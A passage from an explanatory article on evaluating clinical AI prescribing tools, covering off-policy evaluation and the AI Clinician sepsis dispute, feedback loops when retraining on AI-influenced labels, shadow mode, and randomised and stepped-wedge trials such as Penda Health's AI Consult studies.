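The first term is the predicted outcome under the new rule. The second term corrects it using the model's errors on real patients. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts an 18% risk for high-risk patients who follow the advice, and correctly predicts 3% for low-risk ones. The first term averages 10.5%. The model overpredicted by three points for the 800 high-risk patients who followed the advice, so with correct weights of 1.25 the correction is 800 × 1.25 × (−0.03) / 2,000, or −1.5 points, and the estimate is 9%. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average out to zero and the estimate is still 9%, but if both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong.

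All these methods assume no unmeasured confounding, which means that the log contains everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome. No statistical test can confirm this from the log, so a clinician has to judge whether something important is missing.

They also need overlap, meaning that each option the new rule might choose had a real chance of being chosen for that kind of patient. Analysts can check this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example, the 1,000 patients whose clinicians accepted the advice have an effective sample size of 640, which is still plenty. But if clinicians had accepted the advice for only 1% of low-risk patients, ten patients would each have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be about 40. With an event rate of 3%, there is a 74% chance that none of the ten would have an event, and the advice would then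 seem to eliminate the risk for low-risk patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that doubly robust estimates also depend on the effective sample size.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these methods concerns the AI Clinician, a program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published it in 2018. Every four hours, it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The team grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the sequence of actions that leads to the highest reward. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived and -100 if the patient died. The team tried 500 versions and kept the one that did best on test data. Off-policy evaluation suggested that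 this version would have saved more patients than their physicians did.

Overlap is much harder to achieve over a sequence of decisions, because each patient's weight is the product of the weights for every decision. If physicians made the recommended choice half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would receive the recommended treatment throughout a stay of 13 decisions, about the average in the data.

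Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed how serious this problem is in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Three of them, including Komorowski, had also worked on the AI Clinician, and the group trained a similar program on data from 19,275 patients with sepsis. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had weights above zero, and these patients had unusually short stays. Even a policy that always made physicians' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

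With one weighted estimator, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors, because the method kept only the patients who received neither, and these were the healthiest. A model of outcomes estimated the learned policy's value to be so high that it implied no deaths, in a group where 21% had died. The weighted doubly robust estimator used this model and shared some of its overestimation.

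Gottesman and colleagues also found that mortality can be lowest when the physician's dose is close to the program's recommendation even if the recommendation is wrong. Some researchers had used this pattern as evidence that the recommendation was right, but it also appeared for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the lower mortality of patients on small doses can make almost any recommendation look good. The same confounding by indication affects the comparison of accepted and overridden advice.

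In 2019 a group led by Russell Jeter criticised the AI Clinician, reporting that a zero-drug policy usually scored higher than the physicians. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the zero-drug score was based only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician's score did not have this problem because the program recommended higher average doses of vasopressors than physicians gave. Jeter's group had also used its own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both kinds of treatment. In 513 of the 750 states, physicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

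The reply explains the zero-drug result, and its objection that Jeter's sample is small and unusual is fair. But the explanation also shows that a policy can score well because of which patients remain in the calculation. A different bias could affect the AI Clinician's score. If physicians choose an action 5% of the time, it is common enough to evaluate as a single decision, but a sequence of 13 such actions is too rare to evaluate.

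In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, Matsson and Johansson (2021) avoided the objection about the sample by rebuilding the AI Clinician with its original code. The zero-drug policy still scored higher than the AI Clinician, and both scored higher than the physicians. Matsson and Johansson then compared the AI Clinician's choices with physicians' choices for ten typical patients. For two of these patients, the AI Clinician recommended moderate fluids with a low dose of vasopressors. Physicians never gave that combination to such patients, so the AI Clinician's score contains no information about that choice.

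They also used a simulator, in which the true value of a policy is known. Survival scored +1 and death −1, and their most accurate estimates were off by an average of 0.40, which corresponds to 20 percentage points of mortality. An error that large could easily hide the difference between a good policy and a harmful one.

Komorowski and colleagues described the program as a proof of concept and said it needed prospective testing before clinical use. Its critics do not show that its recommendations are bad, and the records contain too few patients treated as it recommends to settle the question.

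### Later studies

Researchers have responded to these problems in different ways. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) introduced an "AI Clinician II" that beat both physicians and the original program under three methods of evaluation. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three methods used the same patients and two relied on the same model of outcomes. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) left out off-policy evaluation, on the grounds that it could give an obviously bad sepsis policy a very high score.

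Poor overlap is still a problem in recent work. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1 out of 500 patients for two of its policies, so nearly all the weight in each estimate fell on one patient. The paper warns against reading its estimates as treatment effects or changes in mortality.

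Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined a case closer to ordinary prescribing, in which a program learned from the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea which combination of blood thinners and cholesterol drugs to prescribe. Weighting the records would have left an effective sample size of only 0.21% of the patients, so Rhee relied on a model of outcomes instead. In one version, the program outperformed physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), well below 0.167, the smallest difference in disability that matters to patients on the same scale. But the E-value was about 18, which would normally suggest that hidden factors could not explain the advantage.

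Rhee then subtracted from the outcomes the part that a separate model could predict from the patient's condition on admission. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. With disability measured after a year, it fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. If the evaluation had been accurate, this subtraction should have made little difference, because a patient's condition on admission is the same under either policy. The advantage probably shrank because the original model had not fully separated the severity of the stroke from the effect of the drugs. The E-value could not reveal this because it concerns factors missing from the data, and severity was recorded. Rhee acknowledges that the subtraction may also remove some real benefit, up to about a quarter by the paper's estimate.

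Renewal decisions are in some ways easier to evaluate than intensive care decisions, because many can be analysed one at a time and clinicians choose each option fairly often in borderline cases. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what physicians already do. A hospital could reasonably use its log to estimate the effect of referring metformin patients at an eGFR of 35 instead of 30, provided that clinicians have already referred some patients in that range and renewed for others. It could not estimate the effect of renewing without a kidney test if clinicians have always required one.

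### Drug-safety studies that don't know about the tool

Prescribing tools can also distort the work of researchers who don't know about them. After a drug is approved, regulators and drug companies keep checking its safety, using reports of side effects and studies of routine records. Dickinson, Teltsch and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Unseen Hand* that AI tools could change the results of this work by steering drugs towards some patients and away from others.

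Suppose two blood thinners are equally safe. Each causes a bleed in 10% of high-risk patients and 2% of low-risk ones, and 30% of the patients on each drug are high-risk, so both have an overall bleeding rate of 4.4%. A widely used prescribing tool then starts steering high-risk patients from drug A to drug B, until they make up 5% of the patients on A and 55% of those on B. The bleeding rate falls to 2.4% on A and rises to 6.4% on B. A researcher who compared these rates would wrongly conclude that B causes more than twice as many bleeds as A, although neither drug has changed.

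A researcher could adjust for risk if the data contained the information the tool used. Insurance claims often don't, because a tool may use laboratory results or notes that claims leave out. Dickinson and colleagues add that hospitals and countries will adopt tools at different times, creating artefacts that are hard to correct. A doctor can also consult a tool on a foreign website, and it is hard to tell how much any tool influenced a particular prescription.

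*The Unseen Hand* is an opinion article with no data, so it does not show how large the effect is. Seven of its twelve authors reported ties to drug or health-data companies, which have an interest in how regulators measure drug safety, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them. The Practice Fusion case shows that hidden influence on prescribing can happen on a large scale. Anyone who studied opioids using insurance claims from 2016 to 2019 would not have known which doctors had seen the sponsored pain alert. Researchers could at least test for such effects if prescription records included the name and version of any tool the prescriber used.

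## Learning from logs that the AI has already shaped

Developers can use a log to change a recommender as well as to evaluate it. They may retrain a model on recent orders or rewrite a rule that clinicians keep overriding. Any distortion in the log then becomes part of the next version and affects patients whose prescribers use it.

### How the loop works

A machine-learning model learns from examples, each with a label, which is the answer the model should give. For a dose recommender, the label is often the dose that the clinician ordered. Before the software arrives, those orders reflect clinicians' own judgement. Afterwards, a feedback loop can form:

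1. The software recommends a dose.
2. The clinician orders that dose, or a different one that the advice may still have influenced.
3. The developers use the final order as a label for retraining.
4. The new version learns partly from its predecessor's advice, and its own recommendations influence the next set of orders.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop as a situation in which a model's training or validation data depend on decisions based on its earlier predictions. This makes validation less reliable because a model will score well when the test answers are doses it suggested.

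Rules can go through the same cycle. A committee might see that clinicians accept 95% of recommendations to halve a drug's dose when the eGFR is below 35, and make the lower dose the default on the order form. Next year's orders will match the rule even more closely, partly because changing a default takes effort. The committee could easily mistake this for proof that the rule was right.

### A recommender that runs 10% too high

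Suppose a dose recommender suggests 10% more than patients need. Clinicians accept 80% of its advice and otherwise order the correct dose, so the average order is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8% too high. If the next version learns to recommend the average order, its advice will be 8% too high. If clinicians keep correcting a fifth of the orders and each new version is trained the same way, the excess in the following two versions falls to 6.4% and then 5.1%.

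With 95% acceptance, the excess is still 8.6% after three retrainings. Halving the error takes about three retrainings at 80% acceptance and between 13 and 14 at 95%.

These figures assume that patients' needs stay the same, that clinicians are equally likely to accept the advice for every patient, and that those who reject it always prescribe the correct dose. They also assume each version learns only from orders placed under the previous one. If each version instead gave equal weight to all orders since launch, the excess after three retrainings at 80% acceptance would be 6.7%, because the earliest and worst orders would still count.

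Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, slows the correction. A clinician who thinks a recommended dose of 110 mg is too high may order 105 mg when the patient needs 100 mg. The general formula is:

e(next) = e × [a + (1 − a) × b]

Here e is the current excess, a is the acceptance rate, and b is the share of the excess that remains when a clinician changes the dose. Without anchoring, b is 0. In the last column of the table, clinicians who change the dose remove half the excess, so b is 0.5.

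| Version | Excess at 80% acceptance | Excess at 95% acceptance | Excess at 80% acceptance with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| First retraining | 8% | 9.5% | 9% |
| Second retraining | 6.4% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Third retraining | 5.1% | 8.6% | 7.3% |

The correction may also stop before the excess is gone. If nobody notices an excess below 5%, clinicians will accept all the advice after the fourth retraining, when the excess has fallen to 4.1%. The excess will then stay at that level.

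A small new error in each cycle can make the excess grow. For example, clinicians might round doses up to the next tablet strength, adding one percentage point to the average order. At 80% acceptance, the excess would settle at 5%, because at that level rounding adds as much as overrides remove. At 95% acceptance, it would climb from 10% towards 20%, even though rounding alone would raise doses by only 1%.

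High acceptance also makes the problem hard to detect by comparing advice with orders. The original advice exceeds the correct dose by 10%, but at 95% acceptance it exceeds the average order by only half a percentage point. Training only on accepted advice, on the grounds that clinicians approved it, would preserve the full 10% error.

In this example, overrides bring the dose down, which supports the proposal in *Learning from Disagreement* to train recommenders on overrides. The paper proposes a closed loop in which overrides improve the recommendations and show where clinicians need support, such as a checklist of contraindications. If more and less capable clinicians converge on the same low override rate, the paper treats this as a sign that the advice is well calibrated and that clinicians can carry it out. But the rates could also converge because both groups had stopped questioning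 the advice.

### When outcomes become labels

Retraining on patients' outcomes instead of clinicians' orders avoids copying doses, but treatment can change the outcomes. In the earlier nausea example, retraining would lower the predicted risk from 40% to 20%. If anaesthetists then stopped giving the drug, 40% of patients would feel sick, and the next version would predict 40% again.

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued that the more a model and the resulting treatment improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warned that refitting may not be the best response and recommended including treatments in the model.

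Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed the problem mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. When developers fit a new risk score to outcomes that the old score influenced, the new score estimates risk for patients whose clinicians can see the old one. Replacing the old score changes how clinicians treat patients, so the new score becomes miscalibrated. Liley and colleagues also showed that performance can worsen even if the methods for fitting the model improve.

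A model's prediction can come true because clinicians acted on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts 9% survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO only when predicted survival is above 10%, so the patient doesn't receive it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0% survival. Even if ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records will not show it.

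### Simulations of repeated retraining

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop in models that predicted death, using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. When a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulation could change the patient's label from survival to death, as if doctors had switched to palliative care. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered labels and repeated the process.

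When simulated clinicians always trusted the model, its false-positive rate (the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die) kept rising from about 20%. In one version of the experiment, the AUC stayed stable through 50 updates. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives, so it measures only how well the model ranks patients. It can stay the same while the model puts more and more survivors above the threshold for predicting death.

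In a worst-case simulation, a frozen model did worse than a regularly updated one when predictions had no effect on the labels, but better when they did. Damage built up more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less. The simulation assumed that false alarms could cause deaths and that nobody could use their judgement to remove an altered label. But in the dose example, overrides keep adding correct labels, so retraining reduces the error. The effect of retraining therefore depends on whether clinicians correct errors faster than the software introduces them.

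*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) extended this work. At a false-positive rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated faster than simpler models because they could fit the corrupted labels more closely. Standard methods of limiting overfitting helped considerably. Frequent retraining did extra damage when developers discarded older data, but made no significant difference when they kept it. The older data in these simulations was clean, whereas in the dose example it contains the original error, so keeping it isn't always safer.

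Successful treatment can also corrupt labels. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. They varied the effective intervention rate, which is the share of correct warnings that clinicians acted on and that prevented the predicted event. When a warning prevented a death, the record showed a patient who had looked likely to die but survived, and the next version of the model was trained on that record.

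One retraining of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74, at an effective intervention rate of only 5%. The model's specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which means that false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors.

That fall may overstate the decline, because performance fluctuated a lot between periods. The average across all retrainings fell less steeply, from 0.60 to 0.48. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly predicted to be low-risk, to represent patients whom clinicians neglected because of a reassuring score. Successful treatment may therefore not explain the whole decline.

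Vaid and colleagues found that one tool can damage the training data for another. They simulated a kidney-injury model that prevented some of the deaths linked to kidney injury, then trained a separate model to predict death. At an effective intervention rate of 50%, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data became survivals. The second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A dose recommender that protects patients' kidneys could similarly affect a mortality model from a different supplier.

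Language models can get worse when they learn from their own text. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained a model on its own output. Physicians had to rewrite more than 85% of the text in discharge summaries from later generations of the model to make it acceptable. Quality would probably decline more slowly at a hospital where clinicians correct the summaries before they enter the training data.

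### Evidence from deployed systems

Evidence from working systems is much more limited, and none of it involves retraining a prescribing tool. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, suggests that there is often no plan to update models in clinical use.

The closest evidence comes from CHARTwatch, which has warned of patients deteriorating on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

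The researchers used the survey and chart review to choose realistic values for a simulation of retraining. The simulation closest to CHARTwatch assumed that alerts prevented about 10% of the bad outcomes they predicted. The AUC changed by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the changes accumulated.

That is a much smaller effect than Vaid and colleagues found, even though the assumed intervention rate was higher. The two studies used different patients, outcomes and assumptions, so it is hard to know which result would apply elsewhere. The Toronto findings come from a conference poster, and only the first part of the study observed a deployed system. Neither study shows what happens after a hospital installs a retrained model and clinicians respond to it.

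### What more records cannot supply

Collecting more records reduces random error but does not fill gaps that affect every record.

The log contains no outcomes for treatments that nobody tried, and a successful recommender can make this overlap problem worse. Once clinicians nearly always accept advice to prescribe 1,000 mg, later records contain almost no evidence about the lower doses they used to order for similar patients.

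Unrecorded reasons for a dose cause a different error. Suppose two patients have the same age, weight and kidney function in the log. The clinician orders 1,000 mg for one and 500 mg for the other, who has told her about several recent falls. If she doesn't record the falls, a model that learns the average order will recommend 750 mg for both patients. Training on many more such pairs would make the 750 mg estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

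The log also leaves out patients who never reached the system. Suppose 1,000 people start a blood-pressure drug, and 100 stop because of dizziness and never ask for a renewal. If 18 of the 900 who do ask mention dizziness, the rate in the renewal log is 2%, but the true rate is 118 in 1,000, or 11.8%. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes a similar problem, in which research based only on diagnosed patients can give a misleading picture of a disease, which leads doctors to keep missing the same kinds of patients.

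### The case for retraining

A developer could avoid these loops by never retraining the model, but the model would then become outdated as patients and practice change. In the dose example, the recommended doses would stay 10% too high without retraining, while even the flawed retraining halves the excess.

Guan and colleagues cite a study of models that predicted deaths in hospital from 1.83 million patient discharge records in Maryland. The models remained useful for more than a year after training, then gradually became less accurate. They also describe a study in which decision support systems trained on older health records performed worse than those trained on more recent records. A language model that isn't updated may keep recommending treatment from an outdated guideline.

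In Feng and colleagues' data on nausea among untreated surgical patients, the frozen model set off the alarm described earlier, whereas a continually retrained model adapted and stayed well calibrated.

More frequent or more complex updates are not always better. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested a risk score in four successive survey populations and found that its performance did not inevitably decline over time, but could not be assumed to stay stable. A flexible refit could perform worse than a simpler update when there were too few events to support it. If a dose recommender's doses were 10% too high for everyone, dividing each one by 1.10 would be safer than rebuilding the model from a few hundred cases.

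### Marking AI-influenced labels

Developers can handle contaminated labels differently only if they know which ones the AI influenced. The log should therefore record whether the clinician saw the advice, as well as the software version and the clinician's earlier plan.

*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging AI-influenced data and pausing retraining when the share of tagged data passes a threshold. A threshold that is too low will block useful updates, and one that is too high will let errors build up. According to the paper, no hospital system is known to do this in practice, and clinicians may see the tags as surveillance.

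Tags can also miss indirect influence. A clinician may follow an AI recommendation in January and then renew the same dose in July without using the software. The July order looks independent of the AI unless the renewal keeps the January tag.

How developers should handle tagged cases is also unclear. Vaid and colleagues tried removing affected patients and, separately, giving the model an input that showed which patients had received an intervention. After retraining, these methods mostly restored the model's precision across thresholds but not its specificity. The methods made no noticeable difference at high intervention rates for the mortality model trained on data that the kidney-injury model had altered.

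In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation, the best practical remedy was to drop every new case in which the model had predicted death. But dropping these cases also improved the AUC when there was no feedback loop, so the gain may not have come from removing corrupted labels. It also leaves the model with almost no recent data on the patients it predicts are most at risk.

The CHARTwatch team removed patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, because treatment might have saved them. Suppose that of 100 patients with alerts, 30 deteriorate, treatment saves 10, and the other 60 were never in danger. Removing the last two groups leaves only the 30 who deteriorated. The model could then learn that nearly every patient with an alert deteriorates, even if it still ranks patients fairly well.

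Dropping accepted orders from a prescribing log has a similar weakness. If clinicians override the advice mostly for frail patients who need lower doses, a model trained only on overrides will recommend doses that are too low for everyone else.

Automatic searches for corrupted labels have also performed poorly. Adam and colleagues (2022) tested three methods on income and credit data. None was good at finding labels that a model's own errors had changed, and on the credit data none did better than chance.

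### Independent labels and unassisted decisions

A hospital can obtain independent labels by asking pharmacists to choose a dose from the patient's record without seeing the software's advice or the final order. Suppose they do this for 400 randomly chosen patients, and the ratio of the software's dose to theirs has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average ratio then has a standard error of 20 / √400 = 1 point, so a 10% excess would be obvious. For a subgroup of 16 patients, the standard error would be 5 points, too large for a reliable correction.

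Like Utah's physician reviewers, these pharmacists may overlook the same problems the software does. Labelling with a language model is cheaper, but the model may make systematic errors of its own. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends recording the source of every label and including AI-labelled cases in random audits.

To test whether AI labels can replace clinicians' labels, the paper proposes training two models that differ only in the source of their labels. Researchers would then compare the models prospectively, with a limit set in advance on how much worse the one trained on AI labels may perform. The paper also reviewed studies of models trained on AI judges' scores, and none had made such a comparison using independent clinical measures.

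Clinicians can also provide independent labels by making a random share of decisions without assistance. The software still logs its recommendations for these patients but doesn't show them to clinicians, which is called shadow mode. In the dose example, unassisted clinicians order the correct dose, so a model trained only on their orders would lose the whole 10% excess at once. Training on assisted and unassisted orders together helps much less. If 10% of decisions are unassisted and acceptance is 80%, the first retraining lowers the excess to 0.9 × 8% = 7.2%, compared with 8% if every decision is assisted.

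Withholding a warning about a lethal overdose would be unethical. For many routine decisions, the clinician can instead enter a dose before seeing the advice. Adam and colleagues (2022) recommend recording clinicians' opinions both before and after they see the prediction, but only for a random fraction of patients, to limit disruption. The difference between the two opinions also measures the software's influence.

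Even unassisted decisions may not stay independent of the recommender for long. A clinician who has used it for three years may have learned from it to prescribe 4% too much, even when working without it. A recommender retrained on these orders would still recommend 4% too much.

### Approving updates against fixed cases

Developers can also use the re-run method from the investigation section to stop a bad update before it reaches patients, if they have a fixed set of cases with agreed answers. Re-running these cases can reveal catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learning from new data loses earlier knowledge, for example about a rare condition.

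The correct answers must not come from orders that the software influenced. At 95% acceptance, the orders from the original version average 9.5% too high. If developers treated those orders as correct, the faulty original would appear to be off by about half a percent and a new version with perfect doses would appear to underdose by nearly 9%, so the hospital would reject the better version.

Developers also need to keep the cases private. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical AI, released 30% of its cases and kept the rest hidden. To see what memorisation would look like, the researchers gave one model the released cases and answers in its prompt and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly worse on the hidden ones. A supplier could accidentally cause the same problem by adjusting its model after each failed approval test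 until it passes.

Monitoring after release needs separate data too. Feng and colleagues require different patients for updating the model and monitoring it, because using the same outcomes for both can bias the monitoring. The fixed cases become outdated, so clinicians should revise the answers when guidelines change and regularly add new cases.

Testing an update on fixed cases or in shadow mode cannot show how it will influence clinicians. A new version might recommend slightly better doses but explain them so persuasively that acceptance rises from 80% to 95%. Clinicians would then correct fewer of its remaining errors, and those errors would persist longer in later versions.

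## Trials and staggered introductions

A log records what clinicians did after receiving the software's advice, but not what they would have done without it. In Heidelberg, many alerts disappeared after doctors changed a prescription, and the researchers could not tell how many would have disappeared anyway. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients helps only partly, because of confounding by indication. A hospital can measure the advice's effect more directly by controlling who receives it and when, so that clinicians with and without it treat similar patients over the same period.

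### Shadow mode

A hospital can run the software in shadow mode, with its recommendations hidden from clinicians, before the advice affects anyone's treatment. The hospital can then count how often the tool would interrupt clinicians, and pharmacists can judge the cases where tool and clinician disagree. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, lists silent shadow trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts among the ways to test a product before broad release.

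In shadow mode, clinicians don't see the software's advice, so the results give only an upper limit on its benefit. Suppose the software flags 300 prescriptions in a month and pharmacists agree that 200 were mistakes. Showing the warnings could have prevented at most 200 mistakes, or 100 if clinicians had acted on half of the correct warnings. Clinicians might also have made new mistakes by following some of the other 100.

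The main drawbacks of shadow mode, in which an AI tool logs warnings that clinicians can't see, are the time reviewers spend and the delay before patients can benefit. It also raises an ethical problem when a hidden warning is urgent. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, ran its AI tool in shadow mode for some clinicians in early 2025. Korom and colleagues report that a patient of one of these clinicians, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool had logged several serious warnings that the clinician couldn't see. A hospital can reduce this risk by sending the most urgent hidden warnings to a senior doctor, but it then has to leave those cases out of the comparison.

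### Randomising patients or clinicians

If a hospital randomises patients, the same clinician sees the advice for some patients and not others. The two groups of patients should then differ only by chance, but clinicians may apply what they learn from the advice to everyone. Suppose the advice cuts dosing errors from 20% to 15%. If clinicians remember it and their errors with the other patients fall to 17%, the measured difference will be two points instead of five, and detecting it would take about six times as many patients.

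Randomising clinicians reduces this contamination, but patients of the same clinician are not independent. With 90 patients per clinician and a similarity (ρ) of 0.05, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + 89 × 0.05 = 5.45, using the formula given earlier. A trial of 9,000 patients would then provide as much information as one of about 1,650 independent patients. Randomising whole clinics reduces contamination further but makes the clustering worse.

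Trials also need funding for follow-up, consent and independent monitoring. They are unethical if good evidence already shows that the advice prevents serious harm, because control patients would go without it. They are equally hard to justify if the hospital knows of a dangerous fault in the tool.

Another approach compares two plans for the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on two outpatient clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians who treated the same patients assessed both plans without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions. This design removes differences between patients, but a health worker who expects feedback may write a less careful first draft. It also can't compare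 patients' outcomes, because each patient receives only one course of treatment.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o at several points in a visit. It then shows green for no concern, yellow for an optional comment, or red for a serious warning that the clinician has to acknowledge. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to receive the tool. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who didn't, over nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025.

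A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. They scored treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. After an introductory month, treatment errors were 12.7% less common in the AI group (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%). The published figures imply that about 49% of visits in the AI group had such an error, compared with 57% in the other group. The treatment score also covered referrals, patient education and follow-up, so not all of these were prescribing errors, but wrong medications were also less common in the AI group.

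When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was only modestly better than chance (kappa 0.22). Such random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious concern is that clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. By the end, their notes averaged about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the other group. The raters saw only the notes, so some of the improvement could reflect better record-keeping. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

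When two OpenAI models rated the visits instead, the reductions in treatment errors were larger, at 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have given better ratings to notes that clinicians had already revised to meet a language model's criteria.

Clinicians' responses to warnings changed during the study. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last check was still red. At first this was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians were often not seeing the warnings or not acting on them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. Clinicians who ignored the most warnings improved at first but later slipped back.

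The 12.7% reduction is therefore the effect of the software and the coaching together. In the introductory month, before the coaching began, treatment errors were only 4.3% less common in the AI group, and chance could explain that difference. A clinic that installed a similar tool without the coaching might see little benefit.

Shadow mode also helps explain the earlier finding that fewer visits began with a serious warning. Among clinicians with the tool, the rate fell from 45% to 35%, probably because they had learned to avoid some mistakes. Penda was still editing the tool's instructions in the first month, which could have made it more lenient, but the same tool was running silently for the other clinicians, and their rate stayed between 45% and 50%.

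Patients' outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better (p = 0.234), but about 61% of patients didn't respond to the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a misleading outcome measure, since 7.9% of those who had received inappropriate medication did so, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Some patients may have gone elsewhere because they wanted a drug that the clinician had rightly refused.

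### The second Penda trial

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having an adverse event such as an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

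Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. This reversal makes the result weak evidence of a benefit, even apart from the wide interval.

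Treatment plans in the AI group did have 71% higher odds of a better rating from the panel. But the trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics among patients with a fever, or in the incorrect use of malaria drugs. The panel considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but judged clinicians' responses to the warnings unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to act on the warnings, which may have limited the effect.

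Contamination may also have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in both groups shared clinics, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult. The trial also began soon after the first study in the same network, so some control clinicians had probably used AI Consult only weeks before. If they had learned from it, their patients would have benefited too.

Researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients. The trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

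### Staggered introduction

A hospital group that plans to give every site the software can introduce it in stages. If the group chooses the order at random, the rollout is a stepped-wedge trial. The group can compare sites that already have the software with those still waiting, to separate the software's effect from changes that affect every site, such as a new guideline.

In the invented example below, three clinics start using the software at different times. Each figure is the percentage of prescriptions with a dosing error, and figures in bold are from periods with the software.

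| Clinic | January–February | March–April | May–June | July–August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | **15** | **13** | **11** |
| B | 24 | 22 | **17** | **15** |
| C | 22 | 20 | 18 | **13** |

Errors at clinic A fell by five points when it started using the software in March. They also fell by two points at clinics B and C, which didn't have the software yet, so the software accounts for only three of the five points.

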